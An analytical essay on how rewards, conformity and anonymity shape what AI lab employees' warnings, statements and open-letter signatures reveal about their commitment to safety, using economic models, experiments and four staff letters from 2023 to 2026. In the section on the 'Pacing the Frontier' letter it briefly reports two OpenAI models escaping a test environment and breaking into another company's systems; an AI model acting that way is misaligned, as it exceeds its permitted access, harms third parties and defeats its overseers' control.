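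In a simplified version, suppose engineers would file an average of 10 warnings each if nobody could see who had filed them. Publicity raises that average by its level multiplied by the engineers' average desire for esteem. The leaders expect that desire to be 2, but it could be anything from 1 to 3. At a publicity level of 1, the average is between 11 and 13, so they subtract 2 and estimate that the engineers would have filed between 9 and 11 warnings each without publicity. At a level of 4, the average is between 14 and 22, and subtracting 8 gives an estimate between 6 and 14, so the leaders know less about what the engineers think even though they receive more warnings.

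In the full model, the best level of publicity is above zero but lower than it would be if the leader could predict people's desire for esteem exactly. One reason is that publicity makes people contribute too much or too little for reasons unrelated to the good's value. If the standard deviation of the leader's uncertainty about the average desire for esteem is half that desire's expected strength, this effect alone lowers the best level by a fifth, provided the leader cares about the burden of contributing. The leader also needs to learn from the average contribution, which lowers the best level further.

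The earlier working-paper version, *Image versus Information* (2016), concludes that privacy should generally be greater in a fast-changing society than in a static one. If that holds for companies, it matters for AI developers, because their staff may have good reason to reassess the risks with each new model.

Visibility also makes people compete for reputation. In Ali and Bénabou's model, observers judge each person against the average, so when everyone does more, each person has to do more to keep the same reputation. People can still behave differently, because those who want esteem most increase their contributions most. In a company that celebrates warnings, the employee who has raised the most may simply be the one who most enjoys recognition.

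Differences in skill make it even harder to infer concern from behaviour. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, consider people who differ both in what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it and in how easily they can do more, which they call gaming ability. As the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about what people would do naturally. Suppose one engineer would write four pages about a model's risks without any reward but finds writing hard, while another would write one page but writes easily. If a promotion depended on the memo, they might write five and eight pages respectively, so the longer memo would come from the engineer who would have written less without a reward.

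In Frankel and Kartik's model, making behaviour easier to manipulate has the same effect as raising the stakes. Using an AI system to help write a memo would be an example. They also find that showing people's actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. If a promotions committee started reading the memos, the launch team might learn less from them.

### The same sentence in two labs

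Raising safety concerns can also lower a person's status. Suppose two AI labs each have 40 employees who are committed to safety and 60 who are not. One lab invites people who raise concerns to meetings with the leadership, while the other regards them as obstructive. An engineer at each lab says, "We should delay this launch by two weeks."

Suppose 40 of 100 employees at a lab are committed to safety. If the lab rewards concern, 36 of them and 48 of the other 60 would voice it, so hearing an employee voice concern raises the chance that she is committed from 40% to about 43%. If the lab punishes concern, only 12 committed and 2 uncommitted employees would voice it, so the same statement raises the chance to about 86%. Silence lowers the chance to 25% in the first case and to about 33% in the second, where most committed employees keep quiet too.

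The 86% figure holds only if uncommitted people have no other reason to speak. An uncommitted person may gain from saying something unpopular if she wants to look fearless, or if she cares more about outside critics' admiration than about her standing in the company. An observer needs to know whose approval the speaker wants, as well as what her managers reward.

Rewarding concern can also make the sentence less informative about the launch. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to address racism. If she says so, the policymaker she advises will think she is more likely to be racist. If she cares enough about avoiding that, she recommends affirmative action, and the policymaker doesn't learn her real opinion. He also has no reason to believe other advisers who sincerely recommend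 it.

The model might apply to a lab as follows. A chief executive wants to launch an AI model only if it is ready, and there is a 50% chance that it is. An adviser's tests give the right answer 80% of the time. He thinks there is an 80% chance that she shares his aims and a 20% chance that she wants a launch whatever the tests show. If she will never advise him again, an adviser who shares his aims reports her result truthfully and a biased one says "launch". If she says "delay", he can be sure that she shares his aims and 80% sure that the AI model isn't ready. If she says "launch", he is 70% sure that it is ready, but the chance that she shares his aims falls from 80% to about 67%.

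Suppose a safety adviser will advise a chief executive on many more launches. Even if her tests show that the model is ready, she has a reason to say "delay", because doing so can earn his trust and make him take her later advice more seriously. Morris shows that this can happen even when an adviser cares only about the quality of present and future decisions. The more often honest advisers say "delay", the more saying "launch" hurts an adviser's reputation and the less the chief executive believes it, so advisers biased towards launching also have less reason to say it. If reputation matters enough, the advice conveys nothing about either the model or the adviser.

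The reverse can happen at the lab that punishes concern. If its chief executive suspects some advisers of wanting a delay whatever the tests show, an honest adviser has a reason to keep bad results to herself. This lab may then release a model that isn't ready, whereas the first may waste two weeks. And if the only people still willing to call for a delay are those who would delay every launch, their call could be good evidence of commitment but poor evidence about the model.

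According to Morris, concern for reputation makes biased advisers give less biased advice, and early advice can help a decision-maker find out whom to trust. Either benefit can outweigh the loss of honest advice, depending on the circumstances, so Morris doesn't conclude that decision-makers should ignore reputations.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, finds that advice can lose value even when nobody suspects an adviser of bias. If a firm evaluates workers by their supervisors' subjective judgements, the workers have a reason to conform to their supervisors' opinions. Suppose an engineer's tests indicate a 5% chance of a serious failure. She might report 8% to a manager who believes it is 10%, and 3% to one who believes it is 1%. Each manager would think the tests largely confirmed his estimate. A manager who is very worried about safety can therefore receive alarming reports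 that mostly reflect his own opinion.

A firm can't easily avoid the pressure to conform, because in Prendergast's model it comes from the incentives that make people work hard. He shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive contracts so that its workers stay honest. Morris's and Prendergast's results are theoretical, and neither economist was writing about AI companies.

### Choosing between better conduct and better information

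A company may care more about what its employees do than about why they do it. Raising R from 3 to 7 increases the number of memos from 24 to 88. If the memos describe faults in the model, the additional ones may be well worth having, because a fault is just as real when the person who found it wanted a promotion.

Suppose each memo is worth 1 to the company, and the manager must also pick one author to run the release review. She is certain to pick a committed person at R = 3, but has about a 55% chance of picking an uncommitted one at R = 7. Ignoring what the company spends on rewards and memos, the 64 extra memos at R = 7 are worth having unless appointing an uncommitted person would do more than about 117 times as much harm as one memo does good. If the extra memos only expressed worry and did nothing to make the model safer, the company would lose information about who is committed and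 gain nothing in return.

Rewards can also encourage waste. Bénabou and Tirole describe how organisations can compete by offering people opportunities to make sacrifices for the sake of reputation, without producing any more of the public good. A safety team would have the same problem if it admired people for working through the night whether or not they found anything.

The effect of rewards also depends on the type of behaviour. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, social pressure amplifies the effect of rewards and penalties on behaviour that most people already regard as a minimum, such as obeying the law. It dampens their effect on rare and heroic acts, which bring less honour as more people perform them. This suggests that a company can reward or enforce routine duties, such as running the required tests, without losing much information. Performing these duties was never strong evidence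 of commitment, and neglecting them would still stand out. The company would lose more information by rewarding acts that only committed people now perform, such as refusing to approve a release at the cost of a bonus.

A company has less need to keep rewards low if it can get the same information another way. In Ali and Bénabou's model, the leader receives her own signal about the value of the public good, and the more accurate it is, the less she loses by making people's contributions visible. An AI company that pays outside testers to examine its models can praise engineers for filing warnings and still find out how risky a model is. But the testers would tell it much less about whether those engineers would support a delay that cost them their bonuses.

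## How does conformity hide what staff believe?

Rewards and penalties can change what employees say about a launch without changing what they think of it. In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran wrote about preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view. Morales and Samahita distinguish this from staying silent. An engineer who says she is happy to launch when she isn't misleads her colleagues, while one who says nothing leaves them unsure what she thinks.

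Staff can feign or hide worry about AI risks to fit in. An engineer who finds the risks trivial may say that they keep her awake if her managers admire worry, while a frightened engineer may join in the jokes about doomsayers if her lab regards worriers as obstructive.

When many people conform at once, they misread one another. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a view that each believes the others hold. Miller (2023) stresses that the whole group must share the error. He contrasts it with the false consensus effect, in which individuals overestimate how similar other people are to themselves.

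Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 engineers privately want to delay a launch. Ten of them say so whatever their colleagues think, and the other 50 would say so if they believed that at least 30 people agreed. Everyone assumes that quiet colleagues are content, so the 50 see only ten worried engineers and keep quiet too. In a second lab, only 20 of 100 engineers are worried, but another 60 pretend to be because they think everyone else is. An observer would conclude that the second lab had eight times as many worried engineers as the first, when it actually has a third as many.

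### What public statements predict

Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, measured how much information listeners lose when people speak under social pressure. He asked 1,699 undergraduates at two University of California campuses how far they agreed, from 0 to 10, with statements on subjects such as Confederate statues, reparations for slavery and preferred pronouns. He promised a randomly chosen group complete anonymity and hinted to the others that fellow participants might see their names and answers.

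Students who expected an audience gave answers closer to the views more acceptable on campus, but only by about 0.13 standard deviations on average. On individual statements, the shift was between 0.11 and 0.33 of a point. Answers on less sensitive subjects, such as school uniforms and import tariffs, hardly changed. The estimated average shift was 0.24 standard deviations in Braghieri's (2021) working paper, which used only the first wave of students, and fell once he had more data.

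The loss of information was larger than these shifts suggest. In the last wave, of 828 students, Braghieri used answers to a question about transgender athletes to predict whether each student gave money to Athlete Ally, an organisation that supports LGBT people in sport. He scored the predictions by the chance that they would rank a randomly chosen donor above a randomly chosen non-donor, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Predictions from private answers scored 0.83, and those from public answers scored 0.73. When he used the answers on all the sensitive subjects to predict whether students called themselves Democrats, the scores were 0.82 and 0.75. *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary by Orlando published by Bocconi University, reports that public statements were 30 to 50% less informative than private ones, measured by how much a statement reduces a listener's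 uncertainty about the speaker.

A small average shift can do this much damage because people don't all shift by the same amount. Suppose engineers rate a model's risk from 0 to 10 in front of a manager who likes to hear worry. If each of them adds 2, the manager can subtract 2 to recover their real ratings, except at the top of the scale, where real ratings of 8, 9 and 10 all become 10. If half of them add 4 and the rest add nothing, the average is still 2 too high, but a rating of 7 could come from someone who thinks 7 or someone who thinks 3. Braghieri calls this scrambling, to distinguish it from pooling, where people with different views all give the same answer.

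On the two campuses, independents and Republicans shifted more than Democrats did, which made students look more united than they were. Braghieri had a separate group of 656 students predict the first group's answers, and Orlando reports that they tended to take public statements at face value when nobody drew their attention to social image. In the earlier working paper, students asked directly about the effect of an audience guessed its average size fairly well, but most didn't realize that political ideology was the main difference between those who shifted a lot and those who didn't. A manager who knows that his staff exaggerate could make a similar mistake by discounting everyone's statements equally.

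Social pressure doesn't always make what people say less informative. In Braghieri's theory, people can mean different things by the same words, and pressure can offset the difference. His subjects were also students on two liberal campuses, and donating during a survey is a much smaller sacrifice than postponing a launch. But his test is close to the one that matters at an AI company, because it compares what people say with what they do when it costs them money.

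### Criticising people who disagree

People who conform may fear that others will see through them, and one way to look sincere is to criticise those who don't conform. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) tested whether people do this even when they privately doubt the norm.

In their first experiment, 52 students each graded three cups of non-alcoholic wine. All of it came from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to one cup. Before giving their own grades, each student saw the grades of four other tasters, who were in fact simulated by a computer. The simulated tasters graded one of the two untainted cups far below the other, and mostly below the vinegar cup. Just over half of the students also graded that cup lower than the identical wine. Another simulated taster then gave the two identical wines the same grade.

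Finally, the students graded one another's skill as tasters, half of them in public and half in private. Among students who had gone along with the majority, those who graded in public rated the majority above the lone dissenter, while those who graded in private rated the dissenter higher.

The second experiment replaced the wine with a deliberately meaningless academic text that the researchers attributed to a Harvard professor. On average, the 76 students graded it between C and D when they judged it privately, and about B minus after four simulated readers had praised it. Students who had praised it themselves rated the one reader who criticized it below the other readers in public, but about the same in private.

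Willer and colleagues also tested whether such criticism makes people look sincere. They had 45 other students read about someone who had publicly praised the text. In one version, this person rated a fellow admirer's competence at 8 out of 10 and a critic's at 3. In the other, both got a 5. Students then guessed how the person had rated the text in an earlier confidential questionnaire. Their guesses averaged 7.73 out of 10 for the person who had rated the critic lower and 6.31 for the one who had rated both equally. Criticising the dissenter therefore made the praise more believable, although the first two experiments suggest that people may criticise dissenters because their own praise was insincere.

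Such criticism probably depends on real doubt about who is right. In a pilot with 18 students, the simulated tasters praised the wine that contained vinegar, and the students didn't follow them. Whether an AI model is safe enough to launch is usually harder to judge than whether wine contains vinegar, so employees may be easier to sway. The participants were also strangers who lost nothing by criticising. Willer and colleagues expect people to criticise less when they have something to lose, and possibly more in groups whose members depend on one another's approval.

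Observers can sometimes see through conformity. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017) had 509 people read about six college freshmen discussing whether their college should ban alcohol. One student turned out to support a ban. The group then learned that someone else had secretly supported it too, and the open supporter hinted that he knew who. Readers rated from 1 to 10 how likely another student was to be the secret supporter.

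When an administrator had asked students to judge one another's opinions, a student who condemned the open supporter's view scored 4.62, and one who called all the views equally valid scored 6.74. When nobody had asked, a student who condemned the view scored 6.02, while those who said nothing averaged 3.83. Readers seem to have wondered why the student who spoke up would attack someone when he could have kept quiet.

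Publicly rebuking colleagues who downplay risks is weak evidence of a commitment to safety. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 employees are committed, and that 20 of them and 24 of the others would publicly rebuke a colleague for calling a risk overblown. An employee who does so has about a 45% chance of being committed, compared with 40% for an employee picked at random. A manager would learn more from whether the critic delays her own project for the tests she demands of other people's. Similarly, in a lab that prizes speed, an engineer who mocks a colleague's fears may share them.

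### Finding out what colleagues think

Rebukes also keep pluralistic ignorance going, because they give people a real reason to fear saying what they think. Without rebukes, the misperception may be easy to correct. According to Braghieri's working paper, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott found that young men in Saudi Arabia underestimated how many of their peers supported women's participation in the labour force. When the researchers told a randomly chosen group the true level of support, without arguing for women's employment, the married men in that group became more willing to let their wives take jobs.

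Such facts can encourage people to express any view they have been hiding. Braghieri also describes a study by Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, in which Donald Trump's rise and victory in the 2016 US presidential election made more people willing to express anti-immigration attitudes publicly. The researchers suggest that people learned from the election how common those attitudes were.

In the first of the two imaginary labs, an accurate count would show that 60 engineers were worried. The silent ones were waiting for only 30, so they would speak up. In the second lab, the count would show only 20 worried engineers, and the 60 who were pretending to worry could stop. Announcing the count would make the first lab sound more concerned about safety and the second less, without changing anyone's opinion of the risk.

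If the 50 silent engineers expect their manager to punish dissent, they may stay silent even after a count shows that most of the room agrees with them. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gelfand, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which accurate information works best in "loose" cultures, where norms are flexible. In "tight" cultures, where norms are strict, making it less risky to speak up can work better.

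### Who joins and who leaves

A lab can also sound unconcerned because its staff are unconcerned. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes several ways a company could take a risk that virtually all its employees would prefer to avoid. In its example, the company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no compensating benefit, and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. The essay argues that bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company's finances, so a company that cared only about its finances would accept the 10% chance.

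One mechanism is selective hiring. Suppose applicants' estimates of the risk are spread evenly from 0 to 20%, averaging the true 10%, and the company hires only people whose estimate is below 4%. Its staff would then put the risk at 2% on average and might sincerely think it worth taking. None of them would be hiding their beliefs, so even a perfectly anonymous poll would find no hidden worry. The essay adds that a company could select people who are too shy to speak up.

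Compartmentalised information can also prevent objections. If an employee would need three facts to recognise the danger, and three teams that seldom talk to one another know one fact each, nobody will object. Even employees who see the danger may find it difficult to act together. If the company would replace anyone who refused to go along, each of them could reason that by refusing she would lose her job and change nothing. The essay advises people to refuse anyway, because replacing them takes the company time and the replacement will probably be less skilled.

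These mechanisms don't require anyone to plot. The essay offers them as proof that such a company could exist, but doesn't claim that they are the main influences on real ones. They show how a hundred engineers who would each give up a bonus to stop a launch may still fail to stop it, which is why an observer can't infer a company's commitment by adding up its employees'.

A commenter who writes as an OpenAI employee agreed with part of the essay. They called selective hiring "very real", because many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and said that many who care a lot become stressed and leave. But they thought the vast majority of their colleagues simply didn't consider that danger serious, and that probably a majority didn't truly take the prospect of human-level AI seriously either. They wrote that for most people a job is just a job, and compared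 OpenAI's staff to Amazon employees, who needn't have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones.

The commenter doubted that compartmentalised information explained much. They said it had been rare so far and that, even where it happened, it seldom determined whether someone worried about extinction. They also didn't think OpenAI often fired people for their fears. They could name only one person whose dismissal might count as punishment for acting on such fears, and called the circumstances complicated. They said most of the worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. They added that safety research got much more support if it could improve a model's abilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product, which may help explain why people with other priorities felt sidelined.

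This is testimony from one person, who introduced most of it as "my guess". Employees learn what colleagues think largely from what those colleagues say, so they can't easily tell hidden worry from the indifference the commenter describes. A trustworthy anonymous survey would find more worry than meetings reveal if most people are hiding it, but not if the commenter is right.

Another participant in the discussion interpreted the same account more harshly. They argued that if worried applicants stay away and worried employees leave because they feel sidelined, the company has in effect filtered out people with strong views on safety. The two participants disagree mainly about how responsible the company is, and an outsider could not settle that by looking at the remaining staff.

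A third participant suggested that many employees accept risks because they think their company would use its power better than whichever rival replaced it. The participant found it worrying that people at so many different AI companies believe this. An employee who reasons this way could support a launch and still be willing to make large sacrifices for safety, so an observer can't infer much about her commitment from her support.

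Departures and hiring can quickly change the share of a company's staff who are committed to safety. Suppose 40 of 100 employees are committed, and in one year ten of them leave, along with ten of the others. The company then hires 120 people, a fifth of whom are committed. By the end of the year, 54 of its 200 staff are committed, so the share has fallen from 40% to 27% even though nobody has changed their mind. If committed employees are still one and a half times as likely as others to voice concern in a launch meeting, the chance that someone who does so is committed is now about 36%, down from 50% a year earlier.

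### Hiring for stated values

A company might ask applicants about safety so that it can hire people who are committed to it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are committed, and that 180 of them and 400 of the others give a convincing answer. If the company hires only from these 580 people, about 31% of its recruits will be committed, up from 20% without the question. But every recruit can give a convincing answer, so a colleague who hears one learns nothing more about whether that recruit is committed.

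If applicants learn what the company wants to hear, the question will no longer help identify committed people, even at the interview. If 720 of the 800 uncommitted applicants prepare a convincing answer, only 20% of those who pass will be committed, the same share as among all applicants. If a company preferred people who play down the risks, its staff's statements would be just as uniform in the other direction.

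Rapid growth makes a single culture hard to maintain, however a company hires. A commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* who worked at OpenAI said it had roughly doubled in size every year they were there. At that rate, at least three quarters of the staff have been there for less than two years. The commenter said recruits from Google and Amazon clustered with others from the same company and kept their former employer's habits. They also said that insisting on shared beliefs would make hiring much harder.

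Unpopular norms may begin more easily in such clusters. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), by Centola, Willer and Macy, describes a computer simulation in which a few fanatics supported a norm and the vast majority opposed it. The norm could not take over when everyone was connected to everyone else, but it could take hold locally and then spread when the simulated people could see only their immediate neighbours. Links between distant parts of the network made this less likely.

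When speaking up about safety is routine in some teams and unwelcome in others, an observer also has to know which team a speaker belongs to. Suppose a lab has two teams of 50, each with 20 members committed to safety. In the first team, speaking up is routine, and 18 committed and 27 uncommitted people do it. In the second, it is unwelcome, and only six committed people and one uncommitted person do. Across the lab, 46% of those who speak up are committed. The figure is about 86% in the second team but only 40% in the first, where speaking up reveals nothing about commitment because committed and uncommitted members are equally likely to do it.

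## What do employees' open letters and public statements show?

An open letter puts hundreds of employees' views on record at once, often with their names, while an observer in a meeting hears only a few people. But everyone signs the same text, so the number of signatures depends on how many people are worried and also on the demands in the letter, who else has signed and who is watching. Between 2023 and 2026, staff at AI companies published four letters that differ in all these respects.

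### Four letters

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign, and threatening to leave for Microsoft if it refused. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped to dismiss Altman. Employees also had a financial stake in the outcome, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Business Insider later reported that some staff had felt pressure to sign.

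So many OpenAI employees signed the open letter that a signature can't have been much evidence either way about whether the signer cared about safety, though some outsiders concluded that the staff didn't. Suppose 40% of the 770 employees, or 308, were committed to safety, and exactly 700 people signed. The committed share of signers would then be between 34% (238 people), if all 70 abstainers were committed, and 44% (308 people), if none were. So whatever anyone's motives, learning that someone had signed could not have moved the probability that they were committed below 34% or above 44%. An abstention could have been much stronger evidence, but only to someone who knew why each person had abstained.

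"A Right to Warn", published in June 2024 with 13 signers, asked AI companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and outside experts, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the 13 signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, six had already left the companies they were writing about, and the seventh, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind. A letter against retaliation will attract people who fear it, so the proportion of anonymous signers can't be taken as typical of OpenAI's staff.

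In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The Pentagon wanted permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had refused, and the signers asked their own leaders to refuse too. When the letter had about 450 signatures, roughly half were anonymous.

The fourth letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A copy of the list made that day shows 1,134 signers, 24% of them anonymous.

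| Letter | What signers demanded | Employers' stance | Signers | Anonymity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter (2023) | The board's resignation and Altman's return | The board opposed it, but senior executives signed | More than 700 | None reported |
| "A Right to Warn" (2024) | Freedom to criticise companies over risks | No endorsement | 13 | 46% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" (2026) | Refusal of two military uses | No endorsement | About 450 at one count | About half |
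| "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) | Government help in preparing to slow AI development | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | 1,134 at launch | 24% |

The share of anonymous signatures was highest in the two letters that asked employers to accept a restriction or turn down a customer. Four letters are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways. The 2023 letter also shows that a low share doesn't necessarily mean that people felt free, because colleagues who press someone to sign aren't satisfied by an anonymous signature.

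### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

The signers wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems might then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They said society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

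The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Fortune that they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). He said they were worried about how the technology was advancing and wanted to be able to slow it later.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of the company's co-founders signed the petition, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both companies' endorsements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic supported the petition and pointed to its own research on AI systems that help to build their successors. OpenAI said it expected the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future"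 and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

These endorsements show that leaders were willing to say in public that AI development could outrun human control, which is awkward for companies that sell AI. They don't show what either company would give up. The signers asked the government to build a system that would delay everyone's launches, and an executive can sincerely want that without ever intending to delay a launch alone. The system should appeal to such an executive, because it would remove the main drawback of slowing down, which is losing ground to rivals. Suppose a two-month delay would cost a company $10 million if it delayed alone but only $2 million if its competitors delayed too. A leadership willing to lose $3 million for safety and one willing to lose $9 million would both support the joint delay and refuse to delay alone, so we can't tell from the letter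 which kind of leadership signed it.

An endorsement constrains a company slightly, since critics can quote it if the company later lobbies against the tools it asked for. The damage would probably be small, because the letter doesn't specify what form those tools should take, and the company could say that it objected only to a particular proposal.

Much the same applies to employees who signed. An Anthropic employee who signed below her chief executive was taking a position that her employer had adopted, and may have gained some esteem by it. Her signature is weaker evidence of commitment than that of someone who signed "A Right to Warn" while still working at the company they were criticising. Jacob Coxon, who later resigned from Anthropic, signed the same statement as hundreds of colleagues who stayed.

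The signatures could also show people that others shared their concerns. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the various labs, and in China and the United States, can see that the others also want to slow down. The 50 engineers in the earlier example had a similar problem. They kept quiet because they could see only ten worried colleagues. A public count can correct that kind of underestimate even if people sacrifice nothing by signing, provided they agree about what they are supporting.

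### Strength against breadth

The signers' comments suggest that they agreed on little beyond the request itself. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an unofficial copy of the list posted by a GitHub user, includes all 70 public comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called deliberate pacing heavy-handed and potentially extreme, and thought it might never be necessary. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, but Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI said his endorsement was conflicted because he distrusted governments with such powerful technology.

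They also disagreed about what slowing down would involve. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China, which he said had shown a desire to collaborate on safety. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down should mean moving effort into safety research rather than slowing research and development. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what "pace" meant.

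Mowshowitz thinks the letter was worded about as strongly as it could be without losing important signers. He praises its drafters for separating preparation from action, for writing "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and for not stating the full extent of the danger. A person could therefore sign without believing that it was time to intervene or that AI might kill everyone.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was much more critical of the same wording. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it might allow. He also objected to the phrase "address emerging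 risks", because he suspected that readers would think of models breaking out of test environments, while signers might mean machines that replace humanity. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz preferred that version too, but expected that many signers would not have signed a statement containing the word "stop".

Both men can be right, because a strong letter and a weak one measure different things. Suppose demands are rated from 0 (none) to 10 (an immediate halt), and the strongest demand each of 1,000 employees would support is spread evenly across that scale. Each employee signs any letter that demands no more than their limit.

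| Strength of the demand | Signers | Average support among signers | Average support among non-signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 500 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 200 | 9 | 4 |

The weak letter attracts four times as many people as the strong one, but it shows only that each signer would support a demand of 2 or more. Readers who assume that all 800 want what the most outspoken signers want will be badly wrong. The strong letter identifies a small group more precisely. But if everyone has had the chance to sign both, declining to sign the weak letter reveals more than declining to sign the strong one.

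A vague letter is also hard to interpret because people can sign it for opposite reasons. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that careless attempts at pacing could do more harm than good, and that he signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Somebody who wants the slowdown tomorrow would sign the same letter. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic avoided this ambiguity by linking in his comment to his essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which supports considerable effort towards restraint but disagrees with advocates who would largely give up technical safety research for it. Comments can clarify what a signer believes, but only about 6% of the signers left one.

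### What the anonymity share measures

A count of the entries in akrolsmir's copy gives these figures. They describe one unofficial snapshot of a list that was still growing.

| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Anonymity share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |

Fear of their employer doesn't easily explain why signers at every company withheld their names. It might explain Google's high share, since Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, didn't endorse the letter. But Anthropic's share was higher than OpenAI's, although Amodei had signed and Altman's name doesn't appear in the copy. It is hard to see why 128 people at Anthropic would fear punishment for agreeing with their chief executive. Some may have signed before they knew that he had, but the list doesn't show whether they did. At Meta, only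 11 signers withheld their names, and three more would have raised its share to 23%.

People have other reasons for keeping their names off a public list. Some dislike publicity. Some may worry about a future employer, or about the government if they hold a work visa. Others may expect abuse from strangers, and an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy wrote that followers who want AI development to accelerate wouldn't like the decision to sign. Company rules about speaking in public could also make people cautious. Stephanie Chan of Google noted that she was signing in a personal capacity, and Mathieu Lariviere of Meta wrote that he wasn't speaking for the company.

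If fear of the employer were the main reason, one might expect anonymous signers to make criticisms that named colleagues avoided. Only five anonymous signers commented, and none attacked their employer. The sharper remarks came from people who gave their names. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely, and Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans, without knowing how to control them, "insane and suicidal". This is weak evidence against fear as the main reason, because a frightened person may not trust an anonymous comment box.

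The share of signers who stay anonymous also has no simple relationship to fear. Suppose 100 people at each of three labs agree with a letter. At a relaxed lab, 80 of them sign, eight anonymously because they value their privacy, so the share is 10%. At a stricter lab, 20 sign by name, 20 sign anonymously and 60 don't sign, so the share is 50%. At the harshest lab, people think managers could trace even an anonymous signature. Only five sign, all by name because they have stopped caring what managers think, so the share is zero. To detect the fear, an observer would need to know how many people agreed with the letter but didn't sign it.

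In 2025 campaigners published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people. According to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, someone at one of the top companies said he would have signed it if he hadn't feared the effect on his career. This is a second-hand account of one conversation, but it illustrates why a list of signatures can miss the people most afraid to sign.

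Someone who only wants to look concerned has no reason to sign anonymously, because nobody can credit them for it. So the 128 anonymous signatures from Anthropic may be more reliable evidence than the 405 named ones that staff there agreed with the request. But they don't show who would accept a loss to support it, since an anonymous signer risks almost nothing. The line between named and anonymous signatures is also blurred. OpenAI's "Roon" is listed under his online pseudonym, but he said he had signed with his real name and that the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler.

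### How many of the staff signed

The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate by Andrew Trask from the evening of 28 July, when the list had grown slightly. By that estimate, 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic (546 of 5,567), 3.3% at OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind (199 of 10,219).

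Trask took staff numbers from LinkedIn, where some employees have no profile and others may be slow to update theirs. He counted signers by searching the letter's web page for company names. The figure for Google is the least reliable, because its signers include people in cloud computing and product management, but the staff count of 10,219 must leave out most of Google's well over 100,000 employees. As a share of the whole company, 199 signers would be less than 0.2%. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is too large to be explained by modest errors in the staff numbers, but it might reflect how actively people at each company collected signatures.

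A recruiter also counts as much as a chief scientist in these percentages. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers focused on prominent people, and that far more than 4% of the most prominent signed. That makes the letter better evidence about senior researchers than about staff in general, though nobody can calculate the share who agreed without a list of the people the organisers approached.

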